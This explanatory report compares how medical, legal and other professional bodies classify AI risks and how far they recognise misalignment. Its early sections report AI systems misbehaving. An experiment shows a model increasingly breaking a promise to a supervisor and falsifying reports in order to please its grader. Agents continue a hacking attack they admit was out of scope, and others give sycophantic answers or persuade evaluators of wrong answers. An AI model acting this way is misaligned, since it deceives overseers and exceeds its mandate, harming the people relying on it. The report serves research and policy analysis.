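# How Medical, Legal, Military, Labor and Humanitarian Bodies Classify AI Risks, and What They Leave Out

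## What a risk list does and what misalignment means

Medical associations, bar associations, defence ministries, union federations and relief agencies publish documents about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Each is a professional body, an organisation that speaks or sets standards for an occupation or field of practice. Their documents usually contain a risk taxonomy, a list that sorts possible harms into named categories, whether or not they call it that. A medical list might include missed diagnoses and leaked records, and a union's list might include dismissal by software and constant monitoring.

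Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, also keep lists of risks. Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that differ from those its makers or users intended, recurs on these lists. It differs from a system attempting the intended job and getting it wrong. To tell whether the professional bodies mention misalignment, a reader needs to know how people draw up such lists and exactly what the term covers.

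### How people make a risk taxonomy

A risk list depends heavily on the cases its drafters start from. Many researchers take their cases from public incident databases, which draw mostly on news reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a rising count in such a database can mean more harm per use, more use, or more reporting. The databases also overrepresent sudden, dramatic events that someone described in English, partly because of how they define an incident. Both databases behind *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) define an incident as a single event, so they rarely include harms that build up over months, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking. Accounts from the people harmed are also rare. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents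 involving children, contains no child's own account, because journalists, litigants, regulators and platforms supplied every record.

Other drafters start from documents. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) describes one list built by extracting 314 types of risk from eight government regulations and sixteen corporate policies. In *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues built a vocabulary of risks from international standards and the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. They revised it through seven successive versions of the Act, then took it through a consensus process in a standards community. A list made this way will contain mostly harms that legislators and standards committees had already noticed.

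New taxonomies are also built from existing ones. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a taxonomy of risks from AI agents at work, draws on 8,356 generated scenarios, 222 recorded workplace incidents and 11 documented agent failures. It matches each case to the nearest category in an older taxonomy of generative AI and adds new categories only for cases that fit nowhere. The result has 15 categories and 44 subcategories. This procedure saves work, but it favours the old categories. If the older taxonomy already has a category for unreliable output, a case in which a system pursued the wrong aim can be placed there without anyone noting the difference.

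Drafters must also decide what counts as a harm, and two current laws differ on this in a way that matters for misalignment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares their definitions. Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" must result in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, also covers harms, but it adds cases where a model deceives its own developer to subvert monitoring, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A system that had deceived its developer but not yet hurt anyone could therefore meet California's definition but would not meet the EU's.

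Sidhu and colleagues distinguish taxonomies that classify why something went wrong from those that classify what harm followed, and they note that reasonable people can classify the same event differently. Some collections do both. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *December 2025 Update* (2025) describes sorting its roughly 1,700 risks once by cause and once by domain. The choice matters for misalignment because misalignment is a cause. A list organised by harm, such as death, debt or lost work, would have headings for the harm to a misaligned system's victims but none for the cause.

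Auditors turn the categories in a risk list into tests, companies use them to document their products, and regulators attach duties to them. The EU AI Act, for example, requires a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to be reported within two days, a death within ten and other serious incidents within fifteen. Researchers use a shared taxonomy to compare sources. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares the risks that developers list with those that researchers list and the harms that reach the news. Risks without a category tend to be left out of all this work.

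### Misalignment, error, misuse, bias and drift

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis guided by over 100 experts, defines misalignment as an AI system's tendency to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. The report describes two ways this can arise. First, developers may give a system a goal that only approximates the one they have in mind. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at answering correctly. Second, a system may learn the wrong lesson from good training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

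Mistakes are the category of risk closest to misalignment. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind separate the two by whether the system knew about the problem. An AI agent that runs a power grid and overloads a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance has made a mistake. An AI system that gives its overseers a persuasive answer it knows to be wrong is misaligned. They use "know" very broadly, so that a bias learned in training counts, and the test doesn't require a view on whether machines are conscious. Ordinary testing reduces mistakes, but for misalignment they would add the precautions a company takes against an untrustworthy employee, such as restricted access and monitoring.

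In misuse, the bad intent is the user's. A hacker who uses an AI system to attack a power company has misused it, and the system may have followed its instructions perfectly. *The Shadow Self* (2026) also distinguishes by cause, attributing misuse to deliberate elicitation, malfunction to unintentional failure, and misalignment to the agent's own preferences or objectives. A case can fall into more than one category, as Shah and colleagues concede. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it.

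Bias, in documents about medicine or employment, usually means that a system serves some group of people worse than others. A hiring program that learns from past decisions and ranks women lower is unfair, but it may be doing what its makers built it to do, which was to imitate those decisions. Statisticians use the same word for error that always points the same way, and they call scattered error variance. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses that distinction to ask what future AI failures will look like. Consistent pursuit of a wrong objective would show up as statistical bias, while inconsistent failure would resemble an industrial accident. The study finds that as models become more capable, their errors grow more consistent on easy tasks but tend to grow less consistent on hard ones. This gives some support to professional lists that focus on unreliability, since it may be much of the problem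 on hard tasks.

Drift has two meanings as well. Engineers and hospital staff commonly use it for a kind of error in which a model loses accuracy over time because patients, equipment or habits change and the model doesn't. Security researchers use "task drift" for a change in what an agent is trying to do. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes an agent that is told to fix a storage overflow and deletes a production database. If the agent is still trying to free up space, it has used far too drastic a method for an authorised purpose. Its task has drifted, and it is misaligned in the sense used here, only if it has abandoned the repair and made destroying data its objective.

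The main difficulty with the concept of misalignment is that the deleted database looks the same whether or not the system was misaligned. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that nobody can infer misalignment from a bad outcome alone, because an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may cause none. Anyone who works backwards from the damage can call almost any result "unintended". He compares this with the law of negligence, which judges conduct by what a person could have known beforehand, and concludes that the intention has to be fixed in advance. His wider thesis, that human values are too various and changeable to give a single target, is more contestable and poses less of a problem here, because a developer's instruction not to attack other people's computers is a clear enough target. He mentions a hacking incident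 involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in which the agents acknowledged in their own text that the attack was outside their intended scope. One agent's text went on, "However task impossible, peers doing it."

### An experiment that separates aims from mistakes

Since outcomes are such weak evidence, the best evidence comes from experiments that change only a system's information about what will earn it a reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a study by the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports one such experiment on a model partway through its training. OpenAI had been training versions of its o3 model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score from a grader, usually an automated program. Trouble arises if the model comes to pursue the grader's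 approval instead of the purpose behind it. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, a model that pursues approval acts the same as one that pursues the purpose, so ordinary observation cannot tell them apart.

The researchers therefore separated the two. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents (memos, news articles, academic papers) and trained two copies of the same model on them. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. For the other, they swapped the two parties' preferences. The documents never showed a model acting on these preferences, so imitation could not explain the result. Describing two opposed parties also mattered, because a model that read only about the grader might have inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing and obliged the grader to help the user.

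Each copy then received a programming task that began with a promise to a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. It could finish the task only by breaking the promise. The researchers did this with one version from early in training and one from late.

| Version of the model | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
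|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Lack of skill cannot account for it, since both copies came from the same version and faced the same task. The developers' wish was also on record before the test, as Großmann's objection requires. The late version followed the grader it had been told about rather than its developers. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. On average across 14 programming tests, on matters as trivial as single or double quotation marks, the grader's influence also grew during training, while results for conflicts between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer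 and colleagues, 2026), includes a small example of the same tendency. A user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

The finding comes from only one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and on two of the four main programming tests the increase was smaller and the evidence mixed. OpenAI had given these versions no safety training, so the percentages do not describe a product on sale. The method passed a reasonable check, identifying the right party in nearly every comparison when the researchers deliberately trained other models to please a known party. The experiment shows that misalignment can occur and be measured, but not how often it occurs in a hospital or a law office.

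### Three grades for a document

A document on AI risk can treat misalignment in one of three ways, and a single question decides each grade.

- **Named.** Does the document describe an AI system acting on an aim that its makers or users did not intend? The word "misalignment" need not appear.
- **Adjacent.** Does it describe only a symptom, such as unpredictable behaviour, and give another cause, such as poor data or a software fault?
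- **Absent.** Does it do neither?

Three invented sentences about hospital software that plans when patients go home illustrate the grades. "The system may learn to record patients as recovered because its targets reward short stays" is graded as named. "The system may behave unpredictably when patient records are incomplete" is graded as adjacent, because it describes odd behavior but attributes it to the records. "Staff must check every discharge recommendation and keep patient data confidential" is graded as absent, although checking might well catch a misaligned system. A document needs only one sentence of the first kind to be graded as named, so the grade measures whether misalignment appears, not how much emphasis it gets.

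Searching for the word "misalignment" would miss some relevant papers and return irrelevant ones, because some authors describe misalignment without using the term and others use it for something else. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) uses it for any breakdown between a programmer and a coding agent that the programmer has to correct, and *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) uses it for a mismatch between the traits a system shows and those that workers prefer for the task. Four ordinary words cause similar confusion. The table below gives their AI safety senses, which follow the glossary of Bengio and colleagues, alongside their usual professional senses.

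| Word | In AI safety texts | In professional texts |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The ability to adjust or halt a system's behaviour | Military and humanitarian: people decide on the use of force. Labor: management directs the work |
| Alignment | A system's propensity to act in line with human intentions, values or norms | Agreement with a policy, guideline or strategy |
| Safety | A system's being unlikely to cause harm, through misuse or malfunction | Medical: patients come to no avoidable harm in care. Labor: workers avoid injury and illness on the job |
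| Autonomy | Of a system: acting with little or no human guidance. Of a person: forming and acting on one's own beliefs and goals | Medical: a patient's right to decide on treatment. Military: a weapon's ability to select and attack targets without further human action |

"Loss of control" is the easiest term to misread. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) collects definitions from AI safety, most of which describe people no longer being able to oversee or restrain an AI system, and notes that authors often tie the phrase to misalignment. In military and humanitarian texts, the phrase means that people no longer decide on the use of force. This could happen even if a weapon worked exactly as its designers intended.

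### Why these five communities, and how to read a silence

The medical, legal, military, labor and humanitarian communities all had rules about harm long before AI, and each aims to protect different people: patients, clients, soldiers and civilians under fire, workers, or recipients of aid. They also use different policy instruments, meaning concrete ways of acting on a risk, such as licences, court rules, treaties and collective agreements. These differences make them useful to compare. The five are only a selection, since bankers, pilots and teachers also have professional bodies. Their documents differ in authority, as some are binding, some state official policy and some give only the views of contributors.

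If a document does not mention misalignment, that does not show what its authors believe about it. For example, the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report discussed bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, left those subjects to others, and explained the change in a footnote. The omission does not mean they stopped believing that those harms exist. When a committee gives no such explanation, its members may have doubted the risk, thought it was someone else's responsibility, or never discussed it. The grade "absent" therefore records only that a document does not mention misalignment. Evidence of what the drafters thought would have to come from minutes, earlier drafts or the drafters themselves.

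## Medical bodies: errors, bias and responsibility for the patient

Doctors have taken up AI quickly, and their associations write mostly about tools they already use. According to the American Medical Association's yearly survey, reported in *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), 81% of American physicians used AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. *WHO warns Europe's AI health governance gap is becoming irreversible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of countries in the European region of the World Health Organization (WHO) use AI for diagnosis, but only one in twelve has a strategy to govern it.

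### How the World Medical Association defines AI

Delegates from national medical associations adopted the *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* in Porto in October 2025. It is official policy of the World Medical Association (WMA) but has no legal force.

The WMA defines AI as computer systems built for tasks that normally need human intelligence. It uses "augmented intelligence" for AI that supports human abilities in healthcare rather than replacing them. The American Medical Association (AMA) had adopted the term in 2018 to reflect "the enhanced capabilities of human clinical decision-making", according to *Why AMA refers to 'augmented intelligence,' not 'artificial intelligence,' in new policy* in Becker's Hospital Review. The WMA also argues that the framing "enables more effective advocacy" with policymakers who default to the broader term "AI".

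This choice of term affects which risks come to mind. "Augmented intelligence" describes a doctor working with software, so when something goes wrong, the obvious explanations are a poor tool or a doctor who relied on it too much. Under the heading "AI is a Tool", the WMA acknowledges that AI systems differ from older instruments in that they "may appear to learn and adapt without continuous human input". Its appendix defines machine learning without that hedge, as algorithms that "autonomously improve their performance at a specific task". In both passages, people set the task and the software gets better or worse at it. Neither passage covers the possibility that training leaves a system pursuing a different goal.

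### Eight kinds of harm

The WMA statement sets out duties for physicians, hospitals, developers and regulators rather than a list of risks. Most of these duties imply a harm, and these harms can be grouped into eight main categories.

| Category | Harm that the WMA has in view | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Patient safety | A tool performs worse on real patients than in testing, or gets worse after a hospital adopts it | Validation in real conditions before wide use, then continuous monitoring |
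| Opacity | Clinicians cannot see the basis for an answer, so they reject useful tools or rely too much on obscure ones | Explanations in proportion to the clinical risk, and a way to challenge or override the answer |
| Bias | Training data under-represent some patients, who then get worse care | Equity assessments before use, and separate monitoring of those groups |
| Patient data | Leaks and unauthorised uses damage privacy and trust | Mandatory security, limits on use, and a right to request removal where feasible |
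| Consent | Patients do not know that AI plays a part in their care, or cannot refuse it | Disclosure where possible, and a right to refuse or dispute |
| Loss of skills | Clinicians who delegate a task can no longer do it when the AI fails | Refresher training with simulations, and documented backup procedures |
| Surveillance of clinicians | Managers use keystrokes, voice recordings or prescribing patterns to punish doctors or set quotas | Prior disclosure and agreement, and separate ethical review of any other use |
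| Environment | AI harms the planet | Environmental assessment alongside clinical validation |

The WMA does not rank these harms or cite any study, incident or figure for them. Its preamble refers only to "lessons learned from early deployments". Bias comes up most often, in at least five paragraphs, while the environment gets one short paragraph. The most detailed rules protect doctors. The WMA sets out four safeguards for data about clinicians, then asks for the same safeguards for patients' data, in addition to its older declaration on health databases.

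The consent rules let patients who cannot follow the technical detail give "consent for governance", which means trusting doctors, hospitals and regulators to protect their interests. These patients depend on those groups having thought of the relevant risks.

### Drift, and the grade for misalignment

The WMA comes closest to discussing misalignment in its paragraph on monitoring. It wants hospitals to check that AI systems "continue performing as intended", because they "can drift from initial performance parameters when encountering new patient populations" or changes in clinical practice, and "even within the same populations over time".

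The grade "named" requires a statement to describe a system that departs from what people intended and has an aim of its own. The WMA statement describes the departure but not the aim, and it attributes the departure to the patients and the practice around the software, so it is graded "adjacent". Its advice to monitor patients' outcomes would still be useful against a misaligned system, because outcomes are harder to falsify than the software's own records. But if discharge software had learned to pursue short stays, a hospital following the WMA would notice that patients were doing badly and then look for a change in its patients rather than in the software.

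A well-known American case shows how a faulty goal can be classified under another heading. *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* (Armitage, 2025) describes a commercial program, affecting over 200 million people, that predicted which patients needed extra help. The program used the cost of care to measure illness. Because American healthcare spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, it substantially underestimated how many Black patients had complex needs.

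Armitage, a British general practitioner, classes this as bias, which is reasonable because the harm fell on one group. But the case is also close to misalignment, because its cause resembles the approximate goals that Bengio and colleagues describe as one route to it. Under Shah and colleagues' test it was still a mistake, since nothing suggests that the program had information showing that cost was a poor guide to illness.

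### What other health bodies put first

**American Medical Association.** The AMA's House of Delegates adopted new AI policies in Chicago in June 2026. The policies are not laws, but they commit the association to lobby for laws. In *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*, which announced the policies, chief executive John Whyte said that AI "should never function as an unaccountable black box".

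He was talking about health insurers, who use AI to refuse or delay payment for treatment. The most specific demands, listed in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026), concern these insurers. They would have to disclose the clinical logic, sources and version history behind each refusal. Auditors would examine the tools at least once a year, and again after any material change to the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines.

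Surveys help explain this priority. According to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026), 61% of physicians worry that AI is leading insurers to refuse more requests for approval, and 75% say that refusals have risen over the past five years. These figures do not measure how much of the reported rise AI caused.

For the tools that doctors use themselves, the AMA's science council reported "opaque model reasoning" and the risk of confabulation, in which a model invents facts. Delegates also recommended training before anyone uses AI to write medical records, and asked the AMA to study how regulators might license AI that performs clinical work on its own. The grade is only just adjacent, because the AMA is concerned with wrong decisions, some of which it traces to out-of-date data, as Henry explains. The word "misalignment" appears in a call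 for research on AI that could "reduce misalignment of clinical risk perception", but there it refers to how members of a care team judge risk, not to a system's aims.

**World Health Organization (WHO).** The WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (January 2024) gives governments non-binding guidance on large multi-modal models, which accept and produce text, images and other kinds of data. The WHO's *New WHO report calls for stronger ethics oversight of AI-related health research* (2026) announces a report on a narrower subject, the ethical review of research.

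The WHO sorts risks by use, which separates problems the WMA groups together. For diagnosis, it lists inaccurate, incomplete or false responses first, followed by poor training data, bias, automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it) and loss of skills. For patients who consult a model on their own, it again lists false statements first, and adds manipulation and care outside the health system. For paperwork, it lists errors and answers that vary with the wording of the request. A second table covers whole health systems, which might overestimate the benefits of AI, lose jobs, or depend on a model that its makers update only for rich countries. The WHO also lists wider social risks, including the dominance of large technology companies, carbon emissions and water use, and the gradual replacement of human experts as a source of knowledge.

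These priorities come from expert judgement. The contributors included specialists in bioethics, law and digital policy, and the guidance builds on principles that 20 experts agreed on in 2021. The two tables are graded as adjacent because they list false and inconsistent answers alongside causes such as poor data and prompt wording. "Manipulation" is the most ambiguous entry. The table does not specify whether a company would design a model to manipulate patients or the model would learn to do so in training, and only the second would be misalignment.

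**Nurses.** The International Council of Nurses took part in the World Health Professions Alliance's *WHA79 Individual Statement*, which the alliance delivered to the WHO's governing assembly on 23 May 2026. The statement is a joint, non-binding position, since the alliance also represents dentists, pharmacists, physiotherapists and physicians. It opens with the requirement that AI support, and not replace, the relationship between patient and professional, then covers accountability, bias, training and confidentiality.

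The WMA gives the final say to a physician, whereas the alliance gives it to "licensed health professionals", a group that includes nurses. Both texts are partly about which people keep authority, but neither discusses whether the software might have a competing aim. The alliance's statement describes no unexpected behaviour by an AI system, so such behaviour is graded as absent. The omission means little because the statement is only a few sentences long.

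**Patient-safety investigators.** ECRI, an American non-profit organisation that tests medical devices and investigates accidents, publishes a ranked list of hazards every year. The ranking is ECRI's own view and has no official force. *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* gives the 2026 ranking, published in January. Misuse of chatbots comes first, ahead of sudden loss of access to electronic records, falsified medical products and misconnected syringes or tubing. ECRI therefore ranks AI on the same scale as hazards unrelated to it.

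ECRI has better evidence for its ranking than the other bodies. It draws on incident investigations, reporting databases and its own tests, and, according to Blum's *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care*, on member surveys and literature reviews. In one test, a chatbot approved placing the return electrode for electrosurgery over a patient's shoulder blade, which could burn the patient. The Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026* explains that ECRI deliberately tested only general-purpose chatbots, not those made for health. The result is therefore weak evidence about the specialised tools in hospitals.

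ECRI uses "misuse" to mean relying on a chatbot for a purpose that nobody has validated, usually without bad intent. It also says that developers program chatbots "to always provide an answer to satisfy the user", even when the answer is unreliable. This passage is the hardest to grade in the five documents, but "adjacent" fits better than "named". ECRI treats the behaviour as a design feature that produces errors, and it attributes the errors mainly to the way language models predict words. The case is close because a patient who wants the truth and gets a pleasing answer is using a system that works towards something the patient did not intend, which would justify "named".

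| Body | Date and status | What comes first | Basis for the priority | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Medical Association | October 2025, official policy, not binding | No ranking; bias recurs most often | No studies or incidents cited | Adjacent |
| American Medical Association | June 2026, official policy, not binding | Opaque tools, above all those of insurers | Council report; physician surveys | Adjacent |
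| World Health Organization | January 2024, guidance to governments, not binding | False or inaccurate answers | Expert judgement | Adjacent |
| World Health Professions Alliance | May 2026, joint statement, not binding | Replacement of the patient–professional relationship | None given | Absent |
| ECRI | January 2026, organisation's own view | Reliance on general chatbots | Incidents, surveys and tests | Adjacent |

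### The physicians who named it

More than two years before the WMA's statement, *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* (Federspiel, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), written by a small group of physicians and public health researchers and published in *BMJ Global Health*, went much further. It treated artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system able to do the full range of human tasks, as a danger to health. Two of the five authors led International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985 and whose members had campaigned as doctors to prevent a nuclear war.

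The Irish Times' *AI poses risk to health of millions and could cause social division* (2023) reports that the article also gave the example of an AI-driven pulse oximeter, a device that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood. The device overestimated oxygen levels in patients with darker skin, who then got too little treatment. The article went on to describe three threats from the way people use AI: manipulation and surveillance, autonomous weapons, and mass unemployment, which harms health.

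The article discusses self-improving AGI last. According to a summary by the Advisory Board (2023), a healthcare research firm, such a system could learn to "bypass human-determined constraints and develop its own purposes". This is misalignment, so this report grades the risk as named in the article. The article called for a moratorium on developing self-improving AGI.

The evidence behind these threats was uneven. For manipulation and surveillance, Federspiel and colleagues could cite elections in Kenya, the United States and France, and AI surveillance in China and at least 75 other countries, as BMJ Group's *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D* shows. For AGI, they cited no incidents and argued from precaution. BMJ Group, which published the peer-reviewed article, labelled it "Analysis; Opinion". Whether the precautionary argument succeeds depends on whether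 doctors should wait for cases before they warn. ECRI's method relies on cases and test results, but the precautionary principle makes sense if the first serious case could be too severe to recover from. However, the same reasoning can support a moratorium on almost anything that someone can imagine ending badly, unless there is some independent reason to think the danger is real.

None of the five lists above repeats the call for a moratorium. The replies and later discussions came mostly from individual authors, whose articles do not commit any association:

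- Faerron Guzmán (2024), in *Global health in the age of AI*, took existential risk as a reason for the global health community to help shape AI, and proposed stronger governance with an emphasis on equity.
- *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, a 2024 review, put more weight on a malicious person using AI to make a biological weapon. It called AI that becomes self-aware and more intelligent than people a "less plausible but not impossible scenario". That is a different worry from misalignment, which does not require self-awareness.
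- Armitage (2025), in *Artificial general intelligence*, complained in May 2025 that health professionals had paid "almost no regard" to threats from AGI.
- *Superintelligence*, an April 2026 article on public health, hoped that international coordination would keep superintelligence "aligned with human interests".

Armitage's September 2025 article gives the fullest medical account of misalignment. He suggests that an AGI told to improve maternal health might force women to be sterilised, since women who cannot become pregnant cannot die in childbirth, and that one told to control infections might quarantine everyone. He also describes a system that appears aligned during training but acts differently afterwards. He proposes that health professionals form a coalition, modelled on the anti-nuclear campaign, to document the health effects of AI and work with AI researchers.

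A weakness of his account is that he limits misalignment to hypothetical AGI and describes present systems as narrow tools. Yet he lists sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user wants to be true, among the harms of present systems and attributes it to reinforcement learning. His example is a chatbot that endorses a patient's plan to stop antipsychotic medication abruptly. This is arguably misalignment in a product that patients already use, so doctors have reason to take an interest in it whether or not they accept any forecast about AGI. The experiment by Højmark and colleagues found a related effect in an existing model.

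The associations have continued to concentrate on clinical practice. In a farewell speech that the World Medical Association (2025) printed in its journal, outgoing president Ashok Philip said that the WMA speaks out once it has checked the facts and decided that a matter falls within medicine and its ethics. He was discussing wars, so the speech is only indirect evidence about AI. The WMA's follow-up has mostly been webinars teaching physicians about AI.

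In July 2026, the clinicians Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker proposed a way to monitor clinical risks that accumulate. Their paper, *From P(doom) to P(harm) in healthcare*, borrows the slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. A month later, American doctors were arguing in public about whether a physician needs to stay involved at all, as Axios reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). That August, the American College of Physicians also published a position paper that, according to Psychiatric Times (2026), asks for transparency, disclosure and fairness in proportion to clinical risk, and for patients to take part in decisions about oversight.

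## Legal bodies: false citations, confidentiality and liability

Most of the medical lists rest on expert judgement. Lawyers can also consult a public record, because courts publish their decisions and a judge who catches an invented precedent usually writes about it. That record covers invented precedents in detail but barely covers most other harms.

Legal bodies identify two kinds of AI risk. The first arises when lawyers and judges use AI at work, and includes false citations, leaked confidential information and unfair billing. The second concerns the law itself: whether courts can trust evidence, who is liable when an AI system causes harm, and how legal institutions would cope with machines more capable than people.

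### Six duties that a lawyer can breach by using AI

The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary association of lawyers, writes model rules of professional conduct, which states adapt into binding ones. In July 2024 its ethics committee applied the model rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. Such opinions are persuasive but do not bind state bars or courts, according to the law firm Katten's summary, *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice*. The committee sorts the risks by the duty a lawyer would breach.

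| Duty | How AI puts it at risk | What the opinion asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The tool gives false or incomplete answers, and the lawyer does not know its limits | A reasonable understanding of the tool, and enough checking for the task |
| Confidentiality | A tool that learns from its users' entries may reveal one client's information to other people | The client's informed consent before the lawyer enters such information |
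| Communication | The client does not know that AI shaped the advice | An answer if the client asks, and disclosure if the output will influence a significant decision |
| Honesty towards the court | A filing cites cases that do not exist or misstates real ones | Review before filing, and correction of any error |
| Supervision | Staff use AI without rules or training | Clear policies and training |
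| Fees | The lawyer bills for hours that the software saved | Charges only for time actually spent |

The committee sets no fixed amount of checking. It writes that the right level "will necessarily depend on the GAI [generative AI] tool and the specific task".

In every row, a lawyer fails in a duty and the AI system is a flawed tool. The opinion is graded adjacent because the committee attributes false answers to limited or outdated data and to software that does not understand the words it produces. Its safeguards would still catch some effects of misalignment, since a lawyer who reads every cited case will notice a false one, whatever produced it.

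### What the courts have added

The best-known breach of the duty of honesty came a year before the opinion. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the two lawyers defended them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Damien Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions, that the judge punished them for defending the fake cases as well as for citing them.

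Later courts have followed the same reasoning. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, collects several of their orders:

- A Colorado lawyer found the false citations before his hearing, did not tell the court, and blamed an intern. He received a suspension of a year and a day and served 90 days of it.
- In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers in Oregon deleted the fake cases from a filing but left in place the statements of law that those cases had supported. The court called this a coverup. Penalties and fees came to $110,204.38, the largest American figure involving lawyers in the database.
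- In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), a federal appeals court fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The judges wrote that an early admission and apology might have earned a lighter penalty.

Under these orders, the duty of honesty requires a lawyer who finds an error to report it and explain where it came from. In *Farris* (April 2026), another appeals court made the duty of competence more demanding. The lawyer had used CoCounsel, a research product made for lawyers, and the court held that the risk persists "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues found false output at rates of 17% to 33% in products of this type, even though they look up real documents before they answer.

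Charlotin had found 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He counts decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use remained an allegation. More than 800 of them involve licensed lawyers, while most involve people who represent themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The ABA's duties therefore do not apply to most people in the database. In October, Vaquill found that only 116 of 587 American entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction. A separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases that month (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

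The problem may be shrinking. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes the decline to better models and tools, and he told Robert that the total is not large "all things considered". The counts for the latest quarters may still rise as he finds more decisions, since a ruling can come months after the filing it concerns. Nobody knows how many filings involve AI, so an error rate can't be calculated from these counts.

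A fall in invented cases would also not fix subtler errors. Hicks describes a test by Harvey, a company that sells AI to lawyers, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a higher court had set aside. A citation checker passes the cited cases because they exist.

These errors also matter for misalignment, because a needless concession looks the same whether the system misjudged the case or was pursuing something other than the client's interest, such as producing a brief that a grader would find reasonable. The Harvey test does not settle which it was, though a mistake remains the simpler explanation. A lawyer who has learned from *Mata* to check for fake cases would not catch a needless concession that way.

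Confidentiality problems are less documented in public records, perhaps because leaks seldom appear in court filings. Katten notes that the Florida Bar goes further than the ABA by recommending that lawyers get a client's informed consent before using any outside AI program if doing so would disclose confidential information. i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026) reports that a federal court in New York has ruled that conversations with chatbots are not privileged, so a client who consults one cannot rely on the legal protection for talks with a lawyer to keep the exchange secret.

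The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe, which represents national bars, published a non-binding guide to generative AI for lawyers in October 2025. The guide covers confidentiality, competence and false output, as the ABA does, but it also treats the lawyer's independence as a value that AI can threaten. A lawyer who relies heavily on one company's product may let that company's choices shape the advice. The guide attributes false output to how the models work, so its grade is also adjacent.

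### The Year 2 report

The ABA's main document on AI and the law is its *Year 2 Report on the Impact of AI on the Practice of Law*. Its Task Force on Law and Artificial Intelligence, which began work in August 2023, released the report on 15 December 2025. According to LawNext, a legal technology news site, the 56-page report covers legal practice and ethics, the courts, law schools, access to justice, the rule of law, and how organisations should govern AI and manage its risks. Throughout the report, task force members and advisers say what they think will be the most important development or challenge of the next two years.

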